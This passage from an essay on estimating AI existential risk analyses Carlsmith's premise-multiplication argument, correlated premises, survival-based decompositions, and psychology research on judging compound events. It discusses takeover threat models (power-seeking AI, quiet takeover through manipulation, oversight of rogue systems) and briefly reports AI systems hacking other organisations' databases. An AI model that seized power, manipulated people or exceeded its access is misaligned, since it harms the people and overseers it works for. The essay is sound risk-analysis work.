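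Premises can also make each other less likely, and ignoring this makes the product too high. For example, a trillion dollars of damage from AI, Carlsmith's fourth premise, might frighten people into preventing the permanent disempowerment in his fifth. Soares doubted this in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He expected few AI failures to do a trillion dollars of damage without killing everyone, and thought people would waste any warning they got. He wrote that COVID-19 was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and that he did not expect the world to ban risky virus research because of it.

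Carlsmith imagined a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before anyone regains control. He thought this could lead to research bans, and even to countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. But he had also been considering raising the probability of his fifth premise, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage might be more likely to end in full disempowerment than he had estimated. Changing it from 40% to 60% would have raised the product of his premises' probabilities from 5.1% to 7.7%.

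### Supposing something and learning it

In probability theory, supposing that something is true should have the same effect as learning that it is, provided one learns nothing else relevant. *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) used three experiments with Princeton undergraduates to test whether people's judgments follow this rule.

The experiment most like AI forecasting was about the 1992 American presidential election. One group of 20 students watched the experimenter look up whether Bill Clinton had won or lost a swing state, then estimated the probability that he had the same result in another. A second group made the same estimate after only supposing the result in the first state. A control group judged the second state without hearing about the first.

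| | Average probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 51% | 0.29 |
| Students who supposed the first result | 53% | 0.25 |
| Students who learned the first result | 64% | 0.18 |

The two states had the same result in 60% of the pairs, so the students who learned the first result were roughly right on average. Those who only supposed it gave almost the same answers as the control group, and the small difference could easily be chance. Their squared error was about the same as if they had answered 50% every time.

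The other two experiments used decks of 20 cards, each showing an animal and a colour. One deck had nine green dogs and two green ducks, so a green card had an 82% chance of showing a dog. Students who saw one half of a card and judged the other were off by an average of 9 percentage points in one experiment and 13 in the other. Students who only supposed what was on the first half were off by 16 and 21 points. In one of the experiments, their answers were further from 50% than those of the students who saw the card, so they were not always too cautious. Only the election experiment is evidence that supposing moves people too little.

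Zhao and colleagues suggest that when people suppose something is true, they fail to imagine what it would be like to believe it. Few people could say in advance how their other beliefs would change if they discovered lions roaming their neighbourhood. Judging Carlsmith's later premises as if the earlier ones were true is at least as difficult.

In the election experiment, supposing moved the average by 2 points and learning moved it by 13. If a forecaster in the example of the hidden cause made the same fraction of each correct adjustment, about 2/13, the three probabilities would be 41%, 45% and 47%, and their product would be 9% instead of 22%. Sixty students are too few to establish the size of the effect, and someone who has spent months thinking about AI may imagine its consequences better than a student answering on the spot. But the experiment supports the view that telling people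 to condition on earlier premises is not enough to make them do it.

### Making the common cause a premise

Soares argued that the future usually surprises people, so if it follows the first few stages on somebody's list, the person who wrote the list probably had some insight, and the remaining stages deserve much higher probabilities. His own quick estimates for Carlsmith's six premises were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. Their product is 69%, which is lower than his three-premise figure, and he took the difference as a sign that he had not fully raised his estimates for the later premises either.

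Carlsmith replied that a good argument includes whatever links the premises as a premise of its own. If Trump's skill as a campaigner would win him every stage, a forecaster should estimate how likely he is to have that skill, and also allow for the chance that he wins without it.

In the example of the hidden cause, this means first estimating the probability that the problem is hard. The hard case contributes 0.3 × 0.9³, or 21.9%, to the total, and the easy case contributes 0.6%. The premises are independent once the difficulty is known, so the forecaster no longer has to work out how much each premise coming true should change the estimates for later ones. But the total now depends heavily on one judgment. Raising the probability that the problem is hard from 30% to 50% would raise the total from 22% to 37%.

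Carlsmith's argument already does some of this, because its third premise is about how hard alignment is. But "much harder" in that premise could mean anything from needing a few more years of research to being beyond human ability. A trillion dollars of damage would be evidence that alignment is at the harder end of that range, so anyone estimating the later premises still has to take that evidence into account.

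The remedy also requires identifying the common cause. Carlsmith's main candidates were a rapid jump in AI capabilities, general incompetence in society's response, and the possibility that Yudkowsky "is right about stuff in general". He saw no direct link between how hard alignment is and how well society responds to it, but evidence that Yudkowsky was right about one would be a reason to trust him about the other. Carlsmith also sketched an argument with only two premises: that AGI arrives by 2070, and that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about the risk if it does.

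Sceptics can use the same arithmetic to see how quickly their confidence should fall. Suppose a sceptic gives 80% weight to their own view, on which each premise has a 20% chance of being true, and 20% weight to a rival view, on which each premise has a 90% chance. They should start by giving each premise a 34% chance. If two premises come true, the weight on the rival view should rise to 84% and the probability of the next premise to 78%. This is hard in practice, because the sceptic has to make forecasts from a view they do not share and may not understand well.

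The chain rule holds however closely the events are related, so none of this is an objection to it. Some defenders of decomposition joke about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the rule is false. Someone who estimates the event's probability holistically must also account for the connections between its parts, but has no separate numbers to check for mistakes in doing so.

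### Correlations among Carlsmith's reviewers

A post on the forum LessWrong looks for common causes behind the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers by calculating the correlation, across reviewers, between their log-odds for each pair of premises. It finds more positive correlations than chance would normally produce and highlights two. Reviewers who thought alignment would be hard also tended to expect AI to disempower humanity, perhaps because both views follow from expecting sudden jumps in capability. Those who expected strong incentives to build the systems also tended to expect the systems to cause great damage, perhaps because they thought society handles powerful incentives badly. The post cautions that its significance test deserves almost no trust, since the correlations are not independent of one another.

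The pattern depends heavily on Thorstad, whose figures for alignment and disempowerment were far below everyone else's. Among the ten reviewers who gave definite numbers for at least five premises, eight of the ten pairwise correlations between the first five premises are positive, but only six are if Thorstad is excluded. Without him, the two pairs that the post singles out still have correlations of 0.68 and 0.62, and the strongest correlation is 0.84, between the feasibility of the systems and the difficulty of aligning them.

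The correlation between people's answers does not show whether any one of them conditioned correctly. Suppose that 30% of a group are sure the problem in the earlier example is hard and give each premise 90%, while the rest are sure it is easy and give each premise 20%. Their answers are perfectly correlated, but everyone has multiplied the right numbers for their own beliefs. Now suppose that everyone in a second group is unsure how hard the problem is and gives each premise about 41%, with small random differences. Their answers are uncorrelated, but they all get about 7% when they should get 22%.

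A researcher needs several answers from the same person to detect bad conditioning. They could ask for the probability of disempowerment if alignment proves hard, if it proves easy, and with no assumption about it. If someone says the difficulty matters a great deal but gives the same number each time, they have not conditioned properly.

The correlations between premises matter more to a reader who cannot decide which reviewer to believe. To that reader, a reviewer who is right about one premise is more likely to be right about the others, so the reviewers' disagreement is another source of correlation.

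### Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves

People are often unsure what probability to give a premise, and may think that anything from 20% to 60% is reasonable. One can represent this by treating the probabilities of two premises, p₁ and p₂, as uncertain quantities. Then:

mean of p₁p₂ = (mean of p₁) × (mean of p₂) + covariance of p₁ and p₂

If the uncertainties about p₁ and p₂ are independent, the covariance is zero, and the mean of the product is the product of the means. If the uncertainty is shared, so that p₁ tends to be high when p₂ is high, the covariance is positive and the mean of the product is higher. The median of the product is usually lower than its mean, because one very low probability makes the product tiny, and no other probability can go above 100% to make up for it.

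Both effects appear in the group where 30% of people assign every premise a probability of 90% and the rest assign every premise 20%. The table compares two ways of drawing answers from this group for three premises.

| | Mean product | Median product |
|---|---|---|
| Draw each answer from a separately chosen person | 7% | 3.6% |
| Draw all three answers from the same person | 22% | 0.8% |

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimated the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by surveying 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. They answered questions based on Carlsmith's premises, but without his deadline and on the assumption that AGI exists. Multiplying their average answers gave 18.7%. Bates then made 5,000 artificial forecasts by drawing the answer to each question separately from a random respondent. From these, Bates concludes that the best estimate is about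 1.6%, and that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

The method comes from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about why humans have seen no alien civilisations. It suits that question because the average number of civilisations can be large even if there are probably none. If a coin toss decides whether there are ten billion or zero, the average is five billion, but seeing none would not be surprising. But the probability of an AI catastrophe is just the average risk over all the worlds we might be in. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 1% or 49%, the overall risk is 25%.

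The mean of Bates's artificial forecasts was 9.65%. The 1.6% figure is the geometric mean of their odds, equivalent to averaging their log-odds, and very low forecasts pull it down sharply. In the coin-toss example, it would give 9% instead of 25%. This kind of average is defensible when pooling several forecasters' opinions, but not when averaging over possible worlds. In 7.6% of the artificial forecasts, the risk was above 35%. These forecasts alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall risk, so the total cannot be 1.6%.

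The 18.7% estimate was higher because Bates had averaged the answers to each question in log-odds instead of taking ordinary averages. Uncertainty did not cause the difference, because with independent draws the mean has to be close to the product of the ordinary averages, however widely the answers vary.

However, drawing the answers independently does lower the mean, because it separates answers given by the same person. Bates later multiplied each respondent's own answers and got a mean of 17.3%, almost twice the mean of the artificial forecasts, though missing answers may explain part of the difference. The essay itself warns that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Separating the answers would make sense if they were correlated only because some people are pessimistic about everything. But it discards useful information if people who are right about alignment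 are also more likely to be right about whether humans can contain a rogue system.

The 1.6% also depends on a few extreme answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the estimate rose to about 7%. Despite these objections, most combinations of the respondents' answers still give a low risk, while a minority give a very high one and account for much of the mean. Bates therefore recommends research into whether the risk in our world is low or high, especially into whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over.

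### Revising the later premises as AI advances

Carlsmith's first two premises, that it becomes feasible to build APS systems and that there are strong incentives to do so, look much safer now than they did in 2021. (One remaining doubt about incentives is that some design falling just outside the definition of an APS system could turn out to be more competitive.) Treating both as true and keeping his original numbers for the rest gives:

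0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099

The estimate is then about 10%, almost twice the original. If Carlsmith conditioned perfectly in 2021, the truth of these premises alone is no reason to change his probabilities for the other four. But if supposing that a premise is true affects judgment less than learning that it is, he may have set those probabilities wrongly. He has also learned more than that the premises are true. "By 2070" could have meant the 2060s, and an arrival in the 2020s leaves over 40 years for the later premises to come true before the deadline. Adding just ten percentage points to the probability of each of the third, fourth and fifth premises would raise the product from 10% to 18%.

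In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Carlsmith wrote that AI had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future, again without giving new numbers for the premises. He added that working through the most promising plan for making superintelligence safe had made him more pessimistic. As he describes it, the plan is to get lucky or to have AI systems do the necessary research, even though people will find it increasingly hard to check their work. This suggests that he now thinks alignment is harder. But the double-digit figure has no deadline, and his earlier numbers for the later premises already give about 10%, so he may not have changed them.

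One forecaster did publish a revision claim by claim. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, returned to an estimate from a year earlier based on 11 reasons why AI might not cause doom. The product rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%, after a year in which AI agents improved greatly and AI made breakthroughs in mathematics. (The 17.42% in the title also takes superforecasters' opinions into account.)

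The new evidence made Robins less hopeful that greater intelligence makes AI morally better, because AI systems had done things they admitted were wrong, such as hacking into other organisations' databases. But it made Robins more hopeful that people could identify and stop a misaligned AGI, and Robins now puts that chance at 30%. AI had caused several serious but limited incidents, and companies and governments had responded, which made a sudden leap from harmless to unstoppable AI seem less likely. Robins's view of whether alignment is solvable did not change.

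Robins already expected rapid progress and had presumably allowed for it, so we would expect a revision this small if Robins had conditioned well. It could also come from someone who was slow to change their mind, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the two sets of numbers alone.

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum post from 2026, describes something closer to the difference between supposing a premise is true and learning that it is. Its author had thought extinction unlikely, partly because they expected politicians and the public to eventually crack down on AI companies. Then a real incident made the risk feel vivid to them for the first time. The author still expects the crackdown and thinks the incident might help bring it about. So seeing an earlier premise come true can make someone more afraid without making them think every later premise is more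 likely.

Forecasters could use future AI progress to test how well they judge later premises as if the earlier ones were true. They would choose a specific event, such as an AI system doing $10 billion of damage, and write down the probability they would give to permanent disempowerment if it happened. If the event occurred, they would estimate the probability again and note what else they had learned since. If many forecasters' second estimates were higher than their first, and the other news did not explain the rise, this would be evidence that they had underestimated the later premises.

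## Listing the steps to catastrophe or the steps to survival

A forecaster who judges conditional probabilities well still has to choose which outcome to break into steps. Suppose that three things must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a 70% chance given the ones before it. The risk is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. If instead three things must all happen for humanity to survive, with the same chances, the probability of survival is 34% and the risk is 66%. A forecaster who finds 70% reasonable for most claims could arrive at either estimate, depending on which steps they listed.

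Restating a list in the opposite terms doesn't change the estimate. If a catastrophe requires three things that have a 34% chance of all happening, there is a 66% chance that at least one doesn't happen and humanity survives. The estimate changes only when the forecaster writes a new list of things that survival requires and gives them middling probabilities too.

Each product is exact only if the outcome happens whenever all the conditions hold and never otherwise. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats purely conjunctive and purely disjunctive models as simplifications. A real disaster might happen if two conditions both hold or if a third does. The table shows how a list can mislead even if every probability on it is right.

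| What the list contains | The risk comes out too low if | The risk comes out too high if |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that must all happen for catastrophe | a listed step is not really required | the list omits a required step |
| Conditions that must all hold for survival | the list omits a required condition | a listed condition is not really required |
| Alternative routes to survival | a listed route does not really save humanity | the list omits a route |
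| Alternative routes to catastrophe | the list omits a route | a listed route does not really end in catastrophe |

### Soares's case for starting from survival

Carlsmith restated his argument positively, as a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, partly because people may consider scepticism more virtuous and so give low probabilities to any claim they are shown. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares replied that this did not address his worry, because humanity still survives in the positive version if any one premise fails. He feared that the final number came from Carlsmith's "choice of which side gets the conjunctions".

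If each required step is given a 50% probability, six steps multiply to 1.6%, as in Silver's forecast about Trump, and three multiply to 12.5%. Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% estimate was close to the geometric mean of those two figures. This is only weak evidence that a pull toward 50% produced Carlsmith's estimate, because correcting his premises for such a pull barely changes their product.

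To show what the opposite argument would look like, Soares listed three conditions for humanity to reach 2070 alive: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that handles alignment competently. A cautious person might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which would make the chance of survival 22.5% and the risk 77.5%. That is close to Soares's own 77%, although he said the three probabilities were not his. He thought forecasters should not only shorten the list of steps to catastrophe but also write a conjunctive account of survival, then work out how both accounts could be true.

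In 2022, Soares published a much longer list of things that have to go right for humanity to survive. For example, a leading organisation needs enough time to align its system before deploying it, and its managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. But he accepted that the conditions are correlated, because a world competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. Adding conditions therefore cannot push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be.

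Lifland, whose estimates for Carlsmith's premises multiplied to 30%, had a related objection. In strategy board games, players often aim for a "win condition", a position from which they are likely to win, instead of just trying not to lose. Lifland thought people should approach AI the same way and ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to imagine one or a few systems and ask whether they would take over. Readers may then forget that many companies and governments could build such systems, and that every one of these builders has to avoid disaster.

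Carlsmith agreed that humanity needs to reach a state in which nobody deploys AI systems that would disempower it, and that he could have emphasised this more. But he thought the chance of a nearly ideal future was too broad a subject, because it would include people misusing obedient AI, disappointing futures that involve no catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that some of these were outside the argument's scope, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

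*AI doom is not only disjunctive* estimates the risk from the first AGI project and from all projects over time. For the first project, it gives a 35% chance that the system has goals that would make taking over useful, 25% that its makers fail to align it, 75% that it gets access to the outside world, and 80% that it is then powerful enough to cause doom. These multiply to 5.25%. The estimate for all projects over time is about 25%. If projects were independent and equally risky, five or six would be enough to reach that total, and 20 would bring it to 66%. The author expects many more projects than that, but also expects their outcomes to be highly correlated and the risk from each to fall as people get better at alignment and monitoring.

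Carlsmith's fourth premise already covers every deployed system, so nothing needs to be added to his product to account for the number of builders. That number is still a reason to check whether his 65% for the premise, or a reader's own figure, reflects every builder.

### Making the two accounts agree

Carlsmith thought that some arguments really are conjunctive, meaning that several things must all be true for the conclusion to hold. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, he thought it right to multiply the small probabilities. The skill, in his view, was to list as many separate steps as the argument has, and no more. Even the simplest case for AI catastrophe seemed to him to have at least two or three: advanced AI arrives, aligning it is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. Soares agreed that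 some arguments are conjunctive and others are not, but maintained that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right.

Carlsmith also denied that Soares's three conditions were all required. Humanity might survive even if advanced AI arrived within 20 years, and a research community that was not very competent might still solve the problem if it were fairly easy. The same objection applies to the longer list from 2022. Soares noted that a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* adds that some of the conditions are nearly certain or have already been met, such as people working on alignment inside the organisations that develop AGI. A long list of near-certainties is not alarming, because ten conditions that are each 99% likely still have about a 90% chance of all holding.

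The law of total probability turns this disagreement into the question of how likely humanity is to survive if at least one of Soares's three conditions fails. If that chance is 40%, and survival is certain when all three hold, the probability of survival is 0.225 + 0.4 × 0.775, or 53.5%, and the risk falls from 77.5% to 46.5%.

The same rule can compare Soares's illustration with Carlsmith's estimate. To accept both the 22.5% for the three conditions and a total risk of about 5%, a person must think that humanity has a 94% chance of surviving even when at least one condition is missing. To accept both Carlsmith's product and a risk of 77.5%, a person must think that catastrophe has a 76% chance even when at least one of his six premises is false. Anyone who finds both of these figures absurd should either choose a total between 5% and 77.5% or change some of the probabilities on the lists.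 (The comparison is rough, since Carlsmith's product covers only catastrophes from power-seeking AI.)

Carlsmith explained the gap by saying that he gave some weight to optimistic answers to many separate questions, including how easy alignment is, how suddenly AI improves, and how well society can correct mistakes. He therefore thought there was a fair chance that several premises were false, whereas Soares was more than 90% sure they were true, and neither list can settle that disagreement.

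### Testing whether each premise is required

The AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen argued that several of Carlsmith's six premises are not required for catastrophe. Larsen repeatedly objected that the failure of one premise does not guarantee a good future. The table shows how likely each premise is to be the first to fail, on Carlsmith's numbers, and what could still go wrong if it does. The routes to catastrophe listed for the second and third premises come mainly from Larsen.

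| First premise to fail | Probability | How AI could still cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 35% | Only through other kinds of AI |
| 2. Strong incentives | 13% | Someone builds a dangerous system for personal reasons |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 31% | Companies that skip a cheap safety step outcompete the rest, a dictator uses obedient AI, or people give AI bad values permanently |
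| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 7% | Only without large-scale damage from AI seeking power |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 8% | Only without AI permanently taking power |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 0.3% | Only through some separate disaster |
| None | 5.1% | All six premises are true |

Larsen accepted the first premise, since everything else depends on it. Larsen found the second odd because money, status and scientific curiosity already give people plenty of reasons to build such systems, and somebody might build one even without strong incentives. Carlsmith, too, expected any omitted routes to mainly involve the second or third premise, but doubted that they made up most of the risk.

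A reader objected that dictatorship and bad values are not alignment failures, since an aligned system could be involved in either. Carlsmith's 5% covers only power-seeking catastrophes, so these routes matter mainly when comparing it with a holistic estimate that includes them.

Larsen treated the last three premises differently because they are hard to judge without first describing what might prevent disaster. For instance, companies and countries might agree to wait until alignment is solved, or governments might control access to computing power and shut down dangerous training runs. Larsen would therefore use a branching tree that includes the steps to both success and doom.

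Participants in a workshop described in the comments under *A model based approach to AI existential risk* found that the fourth premise fits some scenarios badly. An AI might gain power legally, or through manipulation and economic pressure, without first doing a trillion dollars of visible damage. The loss of human control would presumably count as at least that much damage, so the premise may still be true. But a forecaster who pictures a huge accident followed by a takeover would give too little weight to quiet takeovers. The participants thought Carlsmith's model leaned toward optimism, but they did not think the solution was a model in which survival requires everything to go right.

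A forecaster can add omitted routes by estimating the chance of catastrophe in each row of the table and multiplying it by the row's probability. Suppose the chance is 5% if incentives turn out to be weak, 10% if alignment is not much harder, and zero in the other rows where a premise fails. These add 0.05 × 13% and 0.10 × 31%, or about 0.7 and 3.1 percentage points, and raise the total from 5.1% to 8.9%. A single term for "all other routes" would give the same answer if the forecaster set it at 4% of the cases in which some premise fails. Splitting that term by row shows that the third premise deserves the most attention, because each extra 10 percentage points there adds over three points to the total.

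### Alternative routes to survival

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, also starts from survival. It describes four ways humanity could escape, and unlike the items on Soares's list, any one of them would be enough. Scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals could keep it from destroying humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable the systems that would. The paper calculates the risk as the probability that all four fail, estimating each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed.

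If each of the four escapes has a 50% chance, the risk is 6.25%. At 10% each it is 66%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%. The arithmetic is the same as for four required steps to catastrophe, so starting from survival does not in itself produce a high estimate. But it changes what people have to defend, as Cappelen and colleagues intended. To keep the risk at 5% or less, someone who gives an 80% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful must still give at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works. Cappelen and colleagues' estimate covers the next few thousand years, so it should be higher than one that stops in 2070.

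Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, argues that this method tends to overestimate the risk because people will miss some ways of surviving. For example, many powerful, misaligned AI systems might keep one another in check. Cappelen and colleagues mention this possibility and count it as an extreme case of oversight, but Dung replies that it affects the estimate only if the forecaster thinks about it when choosing the probability. Since a list of steps to catastrophe tends to miss other routes to catastrophe, Dung proposes using it for a lower bound on the risk and the list of ways to survive for an upper bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

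These bounds hold only if the probabilities are accurate and each listed escape works. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, gives a reason to doubt that each escape works. AI of limited ability, spread through the economy, politics and the military, could gradually make all of them fragile until a shock makes them collapse together, much as years of falling cash reserves left banks exposed to a financial crisis. A technical barrier to more powerful AI would not prevent that. If Vredenburgh is right, the four-escape calculation can be too low as well as too high.

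The escapes may also depend on one another. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, points out that people might use aligned AI to oversee other AI, so the failure of alignment would rule out some kinds of oversight. If half of the 50% chance that oversight works depends on aligned AI, that chance falls to 25% and the total risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If instead a third of the oversight methods rely on aligned AI and another third on a research ban, and both alignment and the ban have failed, the total risk rises to 10.4%. These adjustments apply only if the forecaster gave oversight 50% without really assuming that the other escapes had failed, because an estimate that did assume this would already account for the dependence.

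Cappelen and colleagues suggest that a forecaster could add a fifth escape for "other survival stories", but Grossi doubts that anyone can give it a sensible number. Giving it a 50% chance halves the risk to 3.1%. If it turns out to stand for four unknown escapes with a 50% chance each, the risk drops to 0.4%. A forecaster can avoid this second drop by fixing the total chance for unknown escapes before dividing it up. Choosing a number is harder to avoid, because leaving the escape out amounts to setting its chance at zero. Giving a range is more honest than choosing a single number or leaving the escape out. If the chance of an unknown escape is between 10% and 50%, the risk is between 3.1% and 5.6%.

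### Alternative routes to catastrophe

A list of separate ways for AI to cause a catastrophe can exaggerate the risk as badly as a list of required steps can understate it. Suppose someone lists ten routes and gives each 5%, because anything lower feels overconfident. If the routes are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 20 routes it would be 64%. But if the right figure for each route was 1%, the total for ten routes would be only about 10%. This is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. People seldom write the calculation down, but they can make the same mistake when they argue that catastrophe must be likely because there are many routes to it.

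Even if 5% is right for every route, the total depends on how the routes are related:

| Relation between ten routes at 5% each | Total risk |
|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 50% |
| Independent | 40% |
| A shared cause makes all of them likelier | 19% |
| All happen or none do | 5% |

The third row assumes a 10% chance that governments and companies are very bad at controlling AI. If they are, each route has a 41% chance, and otherwise it has a 1% chance, for an average of 5%. This shared cause makes a catastrophe less likely than the independent calculation suggests, because the routes tend to occur in the same scenarios rather than in separate ones. In the previous section, a shared cause made a list of required steps more likely to come true than multiplication suggested.

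Routes to catastrophe probably overlap a good deal. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* warns against counting arguments for a position, since they usually share many assumptions. Blocking one route may also make another more likely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) notes that limiting access to powerful AI could prevent some disasters but make it easier for a few people to concentrate power. Forecasters do not agree on a list of routes. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), both the structure of the scenarios and the numbers that go into them are in dispute.

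The remedy is to estimate the probability of each route on the assumption that none of the earlier ones has happened, as Cappelen and colleagues do with their escapes. In the example with a shared cause, the first route still gets 5%, but the tenth should get only about 1%, because if nine routes had not happened, that would be strong evidence that governments and companies can control AI.

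## How holistic estimates of compound events go wrong

When a person's holistic estimate of AI catastrophe is higher than the product of their premises' probabilities, the holistic estimate could be the mistaken one. AI catastrophe is a compound event, because it depends on several other things, and people who judge compound events in one step make systematic errors even on much simpler questions. A person may instead conclude that the product is too low, as did the commenter who rejected Carlsmith's 5% because of how the world looked.

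### Three spinners

In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) tested people on events whose probabilities could be calculated exactly. Each event involved three spinners, which are discs with an arrow and a black sector. The event happened only if all three arrows stopped on black. If each disc was half black, the probability was 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The 210 subjects, mostly students, each judged 12 sets of spinners. Some imagined winning $100 if all three arrows landed on black, and some read the probabilities as numbers instead of looking at spinners.

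The chance that all three arrows land on black cannot be higher than the chance that the least likely one does. Only 22.3% of people respected this limit for all 12 sets, even though Fischhoff didn't count violations of up to two percentage points on the spinners. About 12% broke it every time. The table shows the average answers, with separate columns for the 45% who broke the limit at most twice (Fischhoff called them coherent) and the 27% who broke it at least ten times.

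| Right answer | Everyone | Coherent subjects | Noncoherent subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 7.7% | 1.5% | 19% |
| 1.6% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 30% |
| 12.5% | 32% | 15% | 53% |

Even the coherent subjects' mean estimates for the least likely events were at least five times the correct value. Part of that excess is hard to avoid, because an answer can be far above 0.2% but not far below it. That doesn't explain why people put the chance of three half-black spinners all landing on black at 34% on average, when the correct value is 12.5%.

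People judged single spinners well, estimating about 49% for a half-black one. Multiplying three such estimates gives 12%, close to the correct 12.5%, so multiplication would have been much more accurate than holistic judgment here. The spinners were an easier case for multiplication than AI is, because people could see how likely each outcome was and the spinners did not affect one another.

People estimated about 12% for one spinner with a 12.5% black sector, but 32% for three spinners with the same joint probability, so the error came from combining the spinners. Fischhoff therefore recommended stating a low probability directly instead of presenting it as a conjunction of more likely events. For the same reason, someone who reads Carlsmith's six premises and then gives an overall estimate without multiplying could do worse than someone who never saw the premises.

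Fischhoff also ran the task in reverse, asking people to colour in three spinners to make a lottery with a 25% chance of winning. On average, they coloured a little under 40% of each spinner black, which gives only about a 6% chance of winning. In another version, 115 people judged a health risk from a landfill, which required chemicals to leak, a person to come into contact with them, and that person to fall ill. Their answers were about as inflated as the answers about plain spinners, and it made no difference whether people judged the risk to themselves or to somebody else.

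People made the opposite mistake about the chance that at least one of many events would happen. They put the chance that at least one of 12 single spinners would land on black at 67%, although their own estimates for the spinners implied 99.6%. For the 12 sets of three, the right answer was 45.5%, and the group averages ran from 35% to 54%. These averages were close to the right answer because two errors offset each other. People overestimated the chance for each set so much that their own numbers implied an answer above 70%, but they also underestimated how quickly those chances add up.

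People overestimate the chance that several events will all happen, which can also lead them to underestimate the chance that at least one will. For none of 12 events to happen, all 12 must fail to happen, and people overestimate the chance of that too.

### Stories that seem likelier than their parts

The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, describes the best-known demonstration, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They told 88 undergraduates about Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and worried about discrimination. The students then ranked several statements about her by probability, and 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller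 is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people judging how well a description fits Linda and reporting that as a probability.

Professional forecasters made a similar mistake about world events. At a conference, one group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen, and its estimates were higher.

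A vivid account of an AI that hides its goals, copies itself and releases a pathogen could raise someone's holistic estimate, even though each added detail makes the story less likely. A detailed account of how catastrophe is avoided can mislead in the same way. Yudkowsky warns about reassurances that depend on five things all going right, such as a plan in which a UN commission develops a dangerous technology first, stops it from spreading, and holds out until somebody builds a defence.

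Yudkowsky also points out that human extinction is disjunctive, since any one of many causes would be enough, and that people underestimate the probability of such events. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance, there is a 52% chance that at least one happens. A holistic estimate of AI catastrophe could thus be too high if the person is thinking of a single chain of events, or too low if they are thinking of many separate dangers.

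### Errors from noisy memory

Resemblance cannot explain every conjunction fallacy. People also commit it when they bet on one-off future events, or judge imaginary aliens about whom they have no stereotype. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people do follow probability theory, but with a noisy memory. In their model, a person estimates how often something happens by counting remembered cases, and misreads each case with a small probability d. If the true probability is P, then:

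average estimate = P + d − 2dP

Random misreading also compresses estimates toward 50%. When the misreading rate d is 10%, a true probability of 90% is estimated at 82% on average, and a true probability of 2% at 11.6%. The average estimate for a rare event is too high because there are many more non-cases to mistake for cases than cases to mistake for non-cases.

The model also produces conjunction fallacies. Suppose A has a probability of 10%, and A and B together have a probability of 9%. The average estimates are then 18% and 17.2%, close enough that random variation will often reverse their order.

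Costello and Watts tested the idea on 83 people who estimated how often the weather in Ireland is cloudy, cold, cloudy and cold, cloudy or cold, and so on. The subjects gave an "and" combination a higher probability than one of its parts in 49% of cases. But the model predicts that the noise should cancel in one expression:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

In probability theory this expression is always zero, and the subjects' average was impressively close, at 0.66 on a 100-point scale. But a rival theory could also explain the result. If people estimate "A and B" by averaging the two probabilities with extra weight on the lower one, and "A or B" with the same extra weight on the higher one, the expression also comes to zero. Costello and Watts reply that the averaging theory predicts fewer fallacies when people's answers are noisier, but they found more.

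Noisy memory does not explain the spinner results. In the model, the average estimate depends only on an event's probability, so one spinner and three spinners with the same overall chance should get the same average estimate. However, the spinner subjects were not recalling past cases, and neither are people who estimate the risk of AI catastrophe.

If a similar error affects AI estimates, it can create a gap between the holistic estimate and the product even when the product is nearly correct. Suppose that Carlsmith's six probabilities are exactly what the evidence supports, so the correct answer is 5.1%, and that d is 5%. Someone with this noise would estimate 9.6% on average when asked directly, while multiplying their six noisy estimates would give 4.7% on average. The holistic figure would be about twice the product, although the product would be much closer to the correct answer.

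### Describing an event in more detail

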